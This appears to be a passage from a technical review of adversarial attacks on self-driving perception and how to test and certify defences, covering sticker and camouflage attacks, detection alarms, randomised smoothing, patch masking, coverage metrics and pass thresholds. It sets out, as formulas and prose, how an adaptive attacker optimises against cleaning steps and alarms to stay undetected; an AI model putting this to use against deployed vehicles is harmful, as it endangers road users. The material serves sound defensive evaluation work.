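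In the stop-sign tests, the benefit of adversarial training depended heavily on which attacks were in the training set. Without a defence, YOLOv8 found 61% of the signs under the one-step gradient attack FGSM. After training on RP2 stickers alone, it found 60%, and a third of its detections were false, up from a tenth. Training on a mix of attacks raised the share of signs found to 95%. Auto-PGD should be a stronger attack than FGSM, but the undefended detector still found 89% of the signs under it. Auto-PGD was probably poorly tuned for this task, so resisting it is weak evidence that a defence works.

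Lyu and colleagues also tried adversarial training against their car camouflage, using 500 simulated scenes. BEVFormer-base's precision rose from 0.191 to 0.615, an almost complete recovery, but BEVFormer-small's rose only from 0.285 to 0.479, far below its 0.721 for normal paint. Strong JPEG compression, a simple way to clean images, could even help the attacker. It left precision on the normal car unchanged but lowered it on the camouflaged car from 0.191 to 0.113. Compression discards fine detail, but the researchers had designed the camouflage to have little of it, so the harmful part of the pattern presumably survived.

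### Raising an alarm

An attack detector leaves the image unchanged and flags it as unreliable to the rest of the system. Some detectors look for inconsistencies over time, such as an object labelled as a pedestrian that moves like a car. These checks usually need the bounding boxes and labels that a modular system produces at each step, but end-to-end systems don't provide them.

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) built a detector for end-to-end driving that uses only camera images. They first measured how much three camera attacks harm two driving programs, Transfuser and Interfuser, in closed-loop CARLA tests. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle. Transfuser scored 100 without an attack, 0.13 when they blurred every frame to imitate sound waves disturbing the camera's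 stabiliser, and 36 when they blurred every eleventh frame, about twice a second.

The other two attacks, digitally added ghost objects and the coloured strips that Liao and colleagues studied, had erratic effects. Interfuser scored 74 without an attack and 100 with a medium number of strips in every frame. The tests used one 1.1-kilometre route, apparently with one run per setting, and a single collision with a vehicle lowers the score by 40 points. The collapse under continuous blurring is convincing, but most of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

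The AD² detector compares overlapping views across three cameras and two successive moments, then labels the scene as normal or as one of the three attacks. It labelled all 4,450 test examples correctly, taking 0.16 milliseconds for each on a graphics card. The best rival method labelled 98.1% correctly and was about 20 times as large.

The detector had trained on the same three attacks used in this test, so its perfect score does not show that it would catch others. A general anomaly detector not trained on them recognised every blurred image but none of those with ghost objects. A printed sticker might also escape a consistency check, because it is a real object that looks much the same in every camera's images and from one frame to the next.

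The detector raised no false alarms on the test's 1,780 normal examples, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 0.17%. At 20 frames per second, that would be one false alarm every 30 seconds. Sahu and colleagues suggest that an alarm could trigger a safe stop, but they didn't connect the detector to the driving programs. If an alarm does stop the car, an attacker can block the road by setting it off on purpose.

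### Giving the attacker the defence

None of these three studies reports an attack designed to beat the defence. An adaptive test gives the attacker the defence as well as the network and lets them optimise against both. If D is a cleaning step, the attacker minimises J(M(D(x + δ)), y′) instead of J(M(x + δ), y′). If the defence is an alarm with score A, the attacker minimises

J(M(x + δ), y′) + c × A(x + δ)

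where c sets how much weight to give to staying undetected. If the defence is random, the attacker averages over many draws, as in expectation over transformation. If a step such as rounding has no useful gradient, the attacker replaces it with a smooth approximation or searches by trial and error.

Local gradient smoothing (LGS) finds and smooths image regions with sharp changes between neighbouring pixels, on the assumption that adversarial patches contain sharper changes than ordinary scenes do. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested LGS on a fixed set of patches that hide people from 11 detectors. Average precision was 30.7 out of 100 without a defence, 71.6 with LGS and 76.5 with the best defence. LGS also neutralised a printed patch in front of a real camera.

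An attacker who knows how LGS works can add a loss term that keeps the patch smooth, so LGS no longer finds it. Zheng and colleagues report that this easily bypasses the defence. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, had already found that simple white-box attacks break most defences that preprocess the image, and *DetectorGuard* (2021) lists LGS as one that fails against an attacker who knows about it. Even so, LGS could still score well on a fixed set of attacks four years later.

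A fixed set is also unreliable when it leaves out some kinds of patch. With SAC, a defence that uses a second network to find and cover patches, average precision was 4.2 against one type of patch. Retraining SAC on a large collection that didn't include that type raised average precision to 71.3. But an adaptive attack also defeated SAC easily, so training on a wider range of examples doesn't remove the need for adaptive testing.

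PAD, which uses a large, complex model to separate patches from their surroundings, withstood adaptive attacks better than the other defences. It takes about 30 seconds per image, and in the physical tests it often mistook people for patches and covered them. Zheng and colleagues attribute its resistance to the difficulty of computing useful gradients through it. The result is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because an attacker who searches without gradients might still succeed.

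The same problem affects other defences. A laser attack adapted to pulse fingerprinting defeated lidars that had withstood the original attack, and newly trained adversaries beat every defended Go program. A tester who reports that a defence survived an adaptive attack should therefore say how much computation the attack used, whether the attack defeats the undefended network, and whether it does at least as well as the fixed attacks. If an adaptive attack does worse than a fixed one, its optimisation has probably got stuck.

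### A proof from random noise

A certified bound protects against one class of attacks by proving that no change within a stated limit alters the output. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter presented in 2019, provides such a proof for almost any classifier. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The noise on each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

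Let p_A be the probability that the network gives the most common answer, A, on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up, B. If an attacker changes the image by δ, the distribution of noisy copies shifts by a distance ‖δ‖, but it still overlaps heavily with the original distribution if ‖δ‖ is small compared with σ. The proof gives the largest change in the vote that this shift can cause.

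1. The network answers A on some region of the space of images, and the original cloud has a share p_A of its copies there. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the region.
2. Of all regions with that share, the one that loses most when the cloud moves is a half-space, with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics.
3. For a half-space, only the noise along δ matters, so the problem has one dimension. If Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve, the boundary starts σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the centre and the attack brings it ‖δ‖ closer. The probability of A is therefore still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).
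4. By the same argument, the probability of B rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ).
5. A stays ahead as long as Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ.

Solving for ‖δ‖ gives the certified radius:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and the network classifies 90% of noisy copies as "stop sign" and 5% as "speed limit". Then Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.05) is −1.64, and R is 0.125 × 2.93, or about 0.37. No change to the image smaller than R can alter the classification.

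This radius is small. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value, so changing a single value from black to white gives a distance of 1. A sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels has 1,200 colour values, and changing each by 0.5 gives a distance of 17.3, about 47 times the radius. To certify against that sticker with the same probabilities, σ would have to be about 12, and noise on that scale would make the image unrecognisable.

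The method also lowers the network's accuracy on ordinary images, because the network has to recognise objects through noise. The software can only estimate p_A and p_B from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence, not certainty, and a tight estimate may need thousands of noisy copies of every image. *Detection as Regression* (2020) extends the method to object detectors by taking medians of the noisy outputs, since majority voting doesn't work for box coordinates.

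### Covering the patch

Another group of proofs suits stickers better because it applies to attacks that can change pixels by any amount, but only inside one small area, called a patch. The defence masks parts of the image. If a mask hides the whole patch, the attacker cannot influence what remains.

The patch's location is unknown, so the software tries masks in pairs. Suppose the network labels a clean image correctly under every pair of masks. If an attacker adds a patch, some mask covers it, and with that mask in place the label stays correct wherever the second mask goes. If the first mask misses the patch, the label may be wrong, but a second mask that covers the patch corrects it. Only the correct label can therefore stay the same under every second mask, so the software can return that label.

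*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent rates, for three such defences tested on ImageNet, a standard set of everyday photographs. The images were 224 pixels square, so a 16-pixel-square patch covers about 0.5% of the image and a 32-pixel-square patch about 2%. An image counts as certified if the defence labels it correctly and no patch of the given size can change that label.

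| Defence | Correct on clean images | Certified, 16-pixel patch | Certified, 32-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE (masks) | 81–82% | 63.5% | 53.4% |
| MRCert (masks) | 81.3% | 57.8% | 39.5% |
| VOT-CrossCert (smoothing adapted to patches) | 71.4% | 50.9% | 41.2% |

PatchCURE has the highest rates, but its certificate is valid only if the original image is clean, which testers can confirm in a laboratory but not on the road. MRCert uses up to four masks at once to certify images that may already contain a patch. On images where a real 16-pixel attack had changed the undefended network's answer, MRCert recovered and certified the correct label in 35.1% of cases, while PatchCURE certified none. Certifying the full ImageNet validation set of 50,000 images took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

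A certificate guarantees that the answer is stable, but a defence can still certify the wrong label if the network misclassifies a clean sign. A weaker guarantee is that software will detect any harmful patch, even if it can't recover the right answer. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends this guarantee to images that the network would misclassify even without a patch.

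Certified rates are much lower for object detectors, which have to find every object in a scene. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) divides the image with 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines. For each line, the software covers one side of the image and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then swaps sides, which makes 120 masked images in total. It then merges duplicate boxes in a way that an attacker can't exploit to delete a real object. The defence can run without information about the patch's size or shape, although the proof requires it.

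The researchers set the detector to find 80% of the objects in clean images from a standard dataset. Against a patch covering 1% of the image, they could certify 58.9% of all objects if the patch was far from the object, 46.7% if it was close, and 18.0% if it could lie on the object itself, like a sticker on a stop sign. On a harder dataset, with the detector set to find 60% of the objects, the corresponding figures were 41.5%, 28.8% and 15.5%.

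The guarantee is also modest, requiring only that some box with the right label overlap the object, even slightly. That might be enough to make a car brake for a pedestrian but not to locate the pedestrian accurately. The guarantee covers attacks that hide objects but doesn't rule out phantom detections. Ordinary accuracy falls by only about 1 point, but the detector has to run more than 100 times per image. Xiang and colleagues cut the time for these runs to 40 milliseconds with several optimisations, including running eight graphics cards in parallel.

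Uncertified defences can outperform certified ones against known attacks. Zheng and colleagues attacked YOLOv3 with a single patch and measured an average precision of 69.2 with ObjectSeeker and 87.4 with NutNet, an uncertified defence. NutNet's figure applies only to that attack, while ObjectSeeker's guarantee covers every attack with one patch of the stated size, but only for the objects it can certify.

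Masking transfers poorly to lidar. High-frequency removal affects a whole sector of the view, so a mask that hides all the false points would usually hide the pedestrian too. Certification also cannot recover information that the sensor never received. Published certificates for point clouds generally cover limited changes, such as a small rotation or a few altered points, and there appears to be no certified detection rate for laser spoofing. Sensor fusion is more promising in principle. Developers could prove that a system's camera detections survive any lidar input, but only if its fusion rule accepts objects that only the camera detects. That proof would not cover attacks on the camera.

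### From pixels to stickers, fog and distance

Even a strong certificate is hard to translate into road conditions. A patch certificate holds only for patches up to a set share of the image, and a patch's share grows as the car approaches. A sticker on a sign that covers 0.1% of the image at 30 metres covers 0.9% at 10 metres and 3.6% at 5 metres, so a guarantee for patches of up to 1% stops applying just inside 10 metres. Distance also changes the number of pixels on the sign, which a limit on pixel values doesn't account for. For lidar, a certificate that assumes each point moves by at most a few centimetres doesn't cover spoofing, because false pulses can move points by many metres.

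Pixel limits can also be too strict. Xiang and colleagues note that their proof assumes the attacker can use any pixel values, including colours no printer can produce under any light. So some of the objects they couldn't certify may be safe from any sticker someone could make.

One reply is to set the limit on something meaningful in the first place. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, do this for haze, blur and contrast. They model haze by mixing each pixel x with a haze colour C:

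x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

The haze level, ε, runs from 0, where the image is clear, to 1, where it is a solid block of colour. The tester looks for the lowest ε at which the network misreads a sign. DeepCert starts at 0.5, moves up if the network is right and down if it is wrong, and halves the search interval each time until it is about 0.002 wide. Blur works similarly, with ε setting how widely each pixel spreads into its neighbours.

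This search is fast but could miss a failure. A network that reads a sign correctly at a haze level of 0.5 might misread it at 0.3, which the search never tried. DeepCert can also pass the problem to Marabou, a program that proves properties of neural networks. The haze formula is linear in ε and the networks are piecewise linear, so Marabou can treat the question as a set of equations and inequalities. It looks for any ε between 0 and a chosen limit at which some wrong label scores at least as high as the right one. If it proves that none exists, that kind of haze cannot make the network misread that image at any level up to the limit.

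Paterson and colleagues tried this on small images of German speed-limit signs. They ran the formal proof only on their two simplest networks, which were 82% and 85% accurate, and on 30 images of one type of sign. For each image, the proof and the search gave the same haze limit. This suggests that the quick search may often be good enough, although larger networks could behave less regularly.

Ordinary pixel bounds computed for the same images often gave a different ranking of the networks' robustness than the haze bounds did. For one sign, the first network tolerated changes of 0.002 per pixel value and the second 0.006, but the first tolerated more haze, 0.62 against 0.53. For another sign, the pixel bounds were equal, but the first network tolerated twice as much haze. White haze at a level of 0.6 changes a black pixel by 0.6, which is 300 times a bound of 0.002, so a proof that covers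 only tiny pixel changes gives almost no assurance about fog.

The haze model is simplified, since real fog gets thicker with distance, and an engineer would have to calibrate ε for it to correspond to a visibility in metres. A proof about haze also offers no protection against someone who chooses the pattern on a sign. The method works because a single number describes the haze, and it could probably extend to other changes described by a few numbers, such as a sign's tilt or the brightness of a headlight. An attacker can freely choose hundreds or thousands of colour values on a sticker, so testers still have to rely on masking proofs and adaptive attacks for stickers.

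## Coverage and how much testing is enough

Proofs cover so few attacks that manufacturers have to rely mainly on tests, and they need a way to decide when to stop testing. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed experts from nine companies about how they test driving systems. They found an important gap in how companies judge whether their evidence is comprehensive enough. Nine companies can't represent the industry, but six of them have more than 10,000 employees, so the gap isn't confined to small firms.

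Testers usually measure coverage by listing countable items, such as kinds of weather, and reporting the share that their tests have exercised. The measures differ mainly in what they count, and few studies have checked whether tests with higher coverage find more faults.

### Neurons inside the network

For ordinary software, testers often count the lines of code that ran during the tests. This doesn't work for a neural network, because almost any input runs the same code. *DeepXplore* (2017) reports that ten random images ran 100% of the code of three networks that steer a car, but strongly activated less than 4% of their neurons. It therefore proposed counting neurons:

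neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one test input) / (all neurons)

The software scales outputs to between 0 and 1, and the tester chooses the threshold t. In a six-neuron example from *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the same activations give 67% coverage with t = 0 and 17% with t = 0.75.

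The argument for neuron coverage is that different inputs activate different neurons, so more varied tests should cover more of them. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, *DeepXplore* found that each image activated about 84 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared 74 of these on average, and images of different digits shared 46.

*DeepXplore* also altered images to activate new neurons and make similar networks disagree. Starting from 2,000 images, it found at least 1,720 disagreements for each driving network. In three comparisons on handwritten digits, adding the coverage goal reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14% but made the altered images 7% to 30% more diverse. *DeepXplore* reasonably argues that the number of disagreements is a poor measure of quality because many have the same underlying cause. A more serious problem is that the method reached 100% coverage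 of the driving networks, excluding their fully connected layers, in about 12 seconds from 12 starting images, so reaching full coverage is no use for deciding when a car is ready.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale. They modified two standard attacks to activate more neurons and generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks, including two that steer cars. Only 2 of their 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and successful attacks, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. Because all the faults were adversarial, the study doesn't show how well coverage predicts ordinary errors.

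*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) studied ordinary errors, counting each group of similar misclassified images as one fault. It compared coverage with the number of faults in random sets of 100 to 1,000 images. For four small image classifiers, the correlation ranged from −0.22 to 0.29, and only 2 of 20 results were statistically significant. A measure of how much the images differed from one another had a stronger but still weak correlation with faults, at 0.25 to 0.39.

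*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reviews 19 empirical studies and reports mostly weak links between coverage of a network's internal structure and the network's errors or robustness. In some of the studies, "surprise coverage" did better. It measures how far the network's response to each test differs from its responses to the training data, and counts how many levels of difference the tests reach. In *Black-Box Testing*, however, surprise coverage also had weak and inconsistent correlations with faults.

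*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that adversarial examples occur throughout the space that coverage criteria divide up, so reaching a new part of it doesn't bring a tester closer to a failure. Faults that earlier work credited to high coverage were more likely found because of the adversarial search that produced the tests. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Yang, Shi and colleagues also found coverage-driven methods less effective than gradient attacks. But retraining on gradient attacks didn't repair the defects that the coverage-driven tests had found, so those tests may still be a useful supplement.

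Newer measures can fail in more basic ways. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines one that scores the spread of each neuron's outputs. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger suite still includes the first two. The measure's designers had avoided this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same images changed the score by up to 10.4%. The measure also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

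### Combinations of conditions

Testers can instead count conditions outside the network. Take six that affect how well a camera reads a road sign, from a worked example by Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*:

- rain (none, low, medium or high)
- fog (none, low, medium or high)
- glare angle (none, 0, 30 or 60)
- ambient light (normal, bright or dark)
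- obscuration of the sign (none, 10% or 50%)
- damage to the sign (none, minor or severe)

There are 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Fremont and colleagues completed 25 runs per half-day on their test track. At that rate, running each combination once would take about 35 working days, even with fog available whenever needed.

Pairwise testing needs far fewer runs because it only requires every level of each condition to appear at least once with every level of every other condition. The six conditions form 15 pairs, which have 183 combinations of levels (3 × 16 + 9 × 12 + 3 × 9), and each test covers 15 of them. The tester needs at least 16 tests, because rain and fog alone have 16 combinations and each test can include only one of those. A standard design covers all 183 combinations in 25 tests.

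The saving comes at a cost. Suppose the detector fails only when thick fog, darkness and a half-covered sign occur together. A pairwise suite could include these three tests:

| Test | Fog | Light | Obscuration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | Dark | None | Sign detected |
| B | High | Normal | 50% | Sign detected |
| C | None | Dark | 50% | Sign detected |
| Not in the suite | High | Dark | 50% | Sign missed |

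Together, tests A, B and C include every pair in the dangerous combination, and the detector passes all three. Fog, light and obscuration have 36 three-way combinations, so a suite of 16 tests misses at least 20 of them. All six conditions have 847 three-way combinations, of which 16 tests can include at most 320. Covering all 847 takes at least 64 tests. A remedy that needs fewer tests is to add combinations that experts expect to be difficult, as Hawkins does with fog, low light and obscured signs.

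Pairwise testing is popular because one or two settings are often enough to trigger a failure in ordinary software. Some evidence suggests that counting combinations also helps with neural networks. Kim and colleagues describe a measure that counts combinations of image features learned by a second network, and report that it correlates strongly with fault detection. However, those features differ from an engineer's list of road conditions. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that combinatorial methods lack a systematic way to determine what coverage is meaningful. Test results depend on which conditions and levels the tester chose, so a detector that fails only at a glare angle of 45 degrees could pass every test at 30 and 60 degrees.

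The method does not work for stickers. If each of the 1,200 colour values in a 20-by-20-pixel sticker could only be high or low, there would be about 10³⁶¹ possible stickers. Yet 14 suitably chosen stickers would include every combination of settings for any two values, so a tester could report 100% pairwise coverage without trying any effective attack.

### Roads and scenarios

ODD coverage measures how much of the vehicle's intended operating conditions the tests include. Several international standards deal with parts of this task. ISO 34502 provides a framework for scenario-based safety evaluation, ISO 34503 covers how to specify an ODD, and ISO 34504 lists tags for labelling scenarios. According to BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, ISO 34505 describes how to evaluate test cases and their coverage of requirements and the operational domain.

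A formula from de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, shows how a tester can turn tags into a percentage:

coverage(n) = (1 / (n|L||C|)) Σ Σ min(n, N(L, C))

- L is one of |L| tags, such as "vehicle on the left".
- C is one of |C| categories of scenario, such as another car cutting in.
- N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C that have tag L.
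- n is the number of examples the tester wants of each combination.

The sums run over every tag and category. Taking the minimum stops thousands of ordinary examples from making up for a missing combination.

De Gelder and colleagues applied the formula to more than 200,000 scenarios from drone recordings of German motorways. They used 18 tags and 10 categories, which made 180 combinations. Every combination had at least 10 examples, so coverage was 100% with n = 10. A second measure of coverage, the share of moments in the recordings that belonged to a scenario, was only about 75%. They point out that adding a category for having no vehicle ahead would raise it to 100% without any new driving. The tags also described only vehicles and their movements, so full tag coverage didn't mean that the recordings included fog or darkness.

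Even a correct percentage can hide a serious gap. If 179 of the 180 combinations had 10 examples each and the last had 4, coverage would be 99.7%.

*WM-Cov* (2026) adds pairs of categories, because driving failures often come from interactions between the setting and the behaviour of road users:

coverage = α × (weighted average over single dimensions) + (1 − α) × (coverage of pairs)

The dimensions include the ODD, the type of interaction, the level of risk and the kind of failure. If the tests cover every individual category but only half the pairs, total coverage is 75% when the weight on individual categories, α, is 0.5, and 95% when α is 0.9. A manufacturer should therefore fix the weights before seeing the results. Counting kinds of failure also makes it harder to use coverage to decide when to stop testing, because a system that never fails in a particular way can't fill that category.

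De Gelder and colleagues measured the coverage of recorded traffic but didn't test a driving system with it, so their experiment doesn't show whether better coverage finds more faults. Simulations by Fremont and colleagues suggest why it might not. All the runs were versions of one pedestrian scenario, and 2% were unsafe. A tester who picked 10 runs at random would satisfy a requirement for 10 examples of the scenario but have only an 18% chance of including an unsafe one.

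### Hazards already on the list

Engineers can also list the scenarios they already know to be hazardous and report the share they have tested. This focuses testing on situations that matter, and repeating the tests after each software update can reveal whether an old fault has returned.

The drawback is that the list contains only known hazards. Before researchers trained an adversary against the Go program KataGo, its developers could have tested every weakness they knew of without trying a ring of stones. There appears to be no published evidence that testing a larger share of known hazards finds more unknown ones.

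Testers can roughly estimate how many hazards they have missed by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all hazards, the total is 30 / 0.6 = 50. The teams have found 46 different hazards between them, so they have missed about 4. The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. Teams with the same training and tools will tend to overlook the same hazards, which makes the estimate too low.

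### What a run of clean tests proves

Statistics can give a limit on the failure rate without a list of possible faults, provided the tests are independent random draws from the conditions of interest. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

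The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large n the bound is roughly 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Approximation 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

Three clean runs are therefore very weak evidence. In the car-park experiment on four production cars, most hiding attacks did not succeed in any of their three runs, but each of those attacks could still have had a success rate of up to 63%. Even one perception failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.10% to about 0.16%.

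The bound can support an acceptance criterion in principle, but the amount of testing required soon becomes impractical. Showing that a car has fewer than 10⁻⁸ at-fault accidents per mile, as in the example from Uesato and colleagues, would take about 300 million miles without such an accident. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) cites a figure of over 11 billion miles to demonstrate safety at 95% significance and 80% power. The power requirement adds to the distance because a car that is safe enough must have at least an 80% chance of passing.

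Trials are often less independent than they look. At 20 frames per second, 3,000 frames are two and a half minutes of video, perhaps 30 approaches to a sign lasting 5 seconds each. If the frames within an approach tend to succeed or fail together, the effective number of trials is closer to 30 than to 3,000, and the bound rises from 0.1% to almost 10%. Reusing the same tests after fixing the failures they revealed also breaks the assumption of independence, because the engineers have adapted the software to those tests.

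An overall bound on the failure rate can also hide weak spots. If 3,000 runs are spread evenly over the 1,728 combinations, each combination gets fewer than two on average, and even two clean runs would only bound its failure rate at 78%. Establishing a bound of 0.1% for every combination separately would take about 5.2 million clean runs.

### Why the bound fails against an attacker

An attacker searches for a sticker that works instead of trying stickers at random, using each result to improve the next attempt, and then reuses the one that succeeds. Suppose that one in a million possible stickers hides a stop sign. A tester who tries 3,000 random stickers has a 99.7% chance of seeing no failure, and would then correctly conclude that fewer than 0.1% of stickers work. But an attacker who finds a working sticker can still hide the sign every time.

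The traffic-sign experiment by Sutton and colleagues shows that this happens in practice. On more than 99% of the images where their gradient search found a change that fooled the network, none of 2,000 random changes fooled it. By the formula, fewer than 0.15% of such random changes would fool the network on any one of these images.

More random trials would tighten the bound on how common effective stickers are, but they would not show how hard those stickers are to find. For the bound to be relevant, the trials would have to be drawn at random from what attackers actually do, and nobody has a representative sample of future attackers.

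### Reporting the attacker's effort

A tester can still report how hard they tried to make the system fail. To be useful, a result against an attacker should state:

- what the attacker knew, including whether they had the model's parameters and knew about its defences
- what they could change, such as the area of a sticker or the power and position of a laser
- how many times they could query the system, and whether they saw scores or only final decisions
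- how much searching they did, in optimisation steps, restarts, computing time and working hours
- how often the attack succeeded at several levels of effort, not only at the end

The attack's success rate at several levels of effort shows whether the search had stopped improving or was still getting better when the tester ended it. The reported effort should include earlier work that the attack builds on, listed separately. Such work accounted for more than 90% of the computation behind the adversary that beat the May 2024 network of the Go program KataGo.

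A query budget also has to reflect how many queries a real attacker could make. Road trials are slow, but an attacker who buys the same car and tests its camera on a bench might make thousands of queries quickly. A low budget is therefore reasonable only if the manufacturer can explain what would prevent this.

With these details, the statistical bound can again support a claim, though a narrower one. Suppose a tester runs the same white-box search, with 20 restarts of 1,000 steps each, on 300 randomly chosen road scenes, and it never succeeds. Because the scenes are chosen at random, even though the stickers are not, the tester can say with 95% confidence that this search, with this budget, would succeed on no more than about 1% of similar scenes, but the bound doesn't apply to a better search.

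The main objection is that failing to find a successful attack is weak evidence of robustness. The search software may contain a mistake, the optimiser may get stuck, or the attacker may have chosen the wrong kind of attack. Several Go-playing programs looked robust until a later adversary beat them, and the supposedly stronger Auto-PGD attack did worse than a simple one-step attack against a stop-sign detector.

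Testers can partly answer this objection by checking the search on systems with known weaknesses. Kim and colleagues used a related method to compare test sets, generating 101 deliberately flawed versions of image classifiers and counting how many each set exposed. Ordinary test images exposed 44. Images with adversarial changes too weak to alter the original network's answers exposed 46, although the designers of the coverage measure had assumed that such images were worse tests. An attack team could plant 20 weaknesses in copies of a detector. If its search finds none of them, then its failure to find weaknesses in the real detector is almost no evidence of robustness. That failure would be much more reassuring if the search had found 19 of the planted weaknesses, although these may be easier to find than natural ones.

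If a manufacturer passes when its search finds no successful attack, it has an incentive to search badly. Reporting the search effort makes a weak search easier to spot, but someone other than the manufacturer should set the minimum effort in advance and run at least some of the attacks. They also need to repeat the search when better attacks appear, because an unchanged car can become easier to fool.

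## Pass thresholds for detectors and vehicles

An attack search produces a success rate, and someone must then decide whether it is low enough. Published proposals define the limit differently. One sets the share of video frames in which a detector must find a stop sign, another sets how close the vehicle can get before the detector must be confident, and others count collisions. Most were designed for bad weather or ordinary errors, so it is worth working out what an attacker could do to a system that passes.

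### Ninety-five per cent of frames

Hawkins uses an imaginary sign detector to illustrate ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. His analysis starts from the number of stop signs that the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers combine that number with the frame rate, the car's braking and the number of detections its decision software needs, and arrive at these requirements:

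- The detector finds stop signs on the vehicle's path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.
- Where there is no stop sign, it does not detect one "with a probability > 99% per frame".
- Its mean average precision, which combines missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes in one score, is at least 0.90.
- It keeps that score across the listed levels of rain, fog, glare, light, obscuration and damage.

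The example detector stayed at 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on the DeepCert scale. These numbers are illustrative, and Hawkins does not say how many misses are permitted per 1,000 miles.

At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), a car covers 80 metres in about six seconds. A camera running at 20 frames per second records about 119 frames in that time, and the requirement allows the detector to miss about six of them, even consecutively. Six consecutive misses last 0.3 seconds, during which the car travels 4 metres. A tracker that is already tracking the sign would normally bridge that gap.

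If each frame has an independent 5% chance of a miss, the chance of missing six given frames in a row is 0.05⁶, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. Even a six-frame gap would therefore occur on only about two approaches in a million, and missing the sign in all 119 frames is practically impossible.

The 95% is an average over all the signs in the test, so a detector that finds 19 signs in every frame and never finds the twentieth also scores 95%. Suppose a vehicle meets 500 stop signs in 1,000 miles and may miss at most one. A 95% per-frame detection rate is more than good enough if misses are independent from frame to frame, but if they are concentrated on particular signs, the vehicle could miss 25.

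A sticker concentrates misses in this way because the same pattern appears in every frame. It also hardly affects the average score. If one sign in 1,000 carries a pattern that hides it completely, a detector that would otherwise score 96% still scores 95.9% and passes. The SysHA and SysAA formulas, which convert per-frame rates into success over a whole approach, don't solve this problem because they also assume that frames are independent.

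Hawkins's table of conditions includes no deliberate attacks. The closest entries are obscuration, at 10% or 50% of the sign, and damage. Mud covering 10% of a sign only removes information, while an optimised sticker of the same size adds misleading information. Zhu and colleagues found that adversarial patches harmed a detector far more than plain grey ones, so a detector could pass at 10% obscuration and fail against a sticker covering the same area.

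A simple improvement would be to apply the 95% requirement separately to every attacked sign, instead of averaging attacked signs with ordinary ones. The detector that Zhao and colleagues attacked with printed signs would fail by a wide margin, and the retrained detector that Chen and colleagues tested would barely pass, even against a simple one-step attack.

The requirement on false detections is ambiguous. It may mean that 99% of frames must be free of false stop signs. At 20 frames per second, that allows an average of one false detection every five seconds, which is tolerable if they are scattered but not if an attacker can produce 20 in a row. It may instead mean that the detector must not report a false sign with more than 99% confidence, which would allow one reported at 98%. A limit on consecutive false detections would be clearer and more relevant to appearing attacks.

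The position requirement is much stricter than the precision score used in its place. With a typical focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 75 centimetres wide is about 9 pixels wide in the image at 80 metres. If the software judged distance from the sign's width alone, a one-pixel error would put the estimated position off by 8 to 10 metres. The box would still overlap the true one enough to count as correct under the usual scoring rules. Hawkins notes that a manufacturer has to justify the link between box overlap and position error in metres. An attack that shifts boxes slightly could cause a large position error without lowering the score much.

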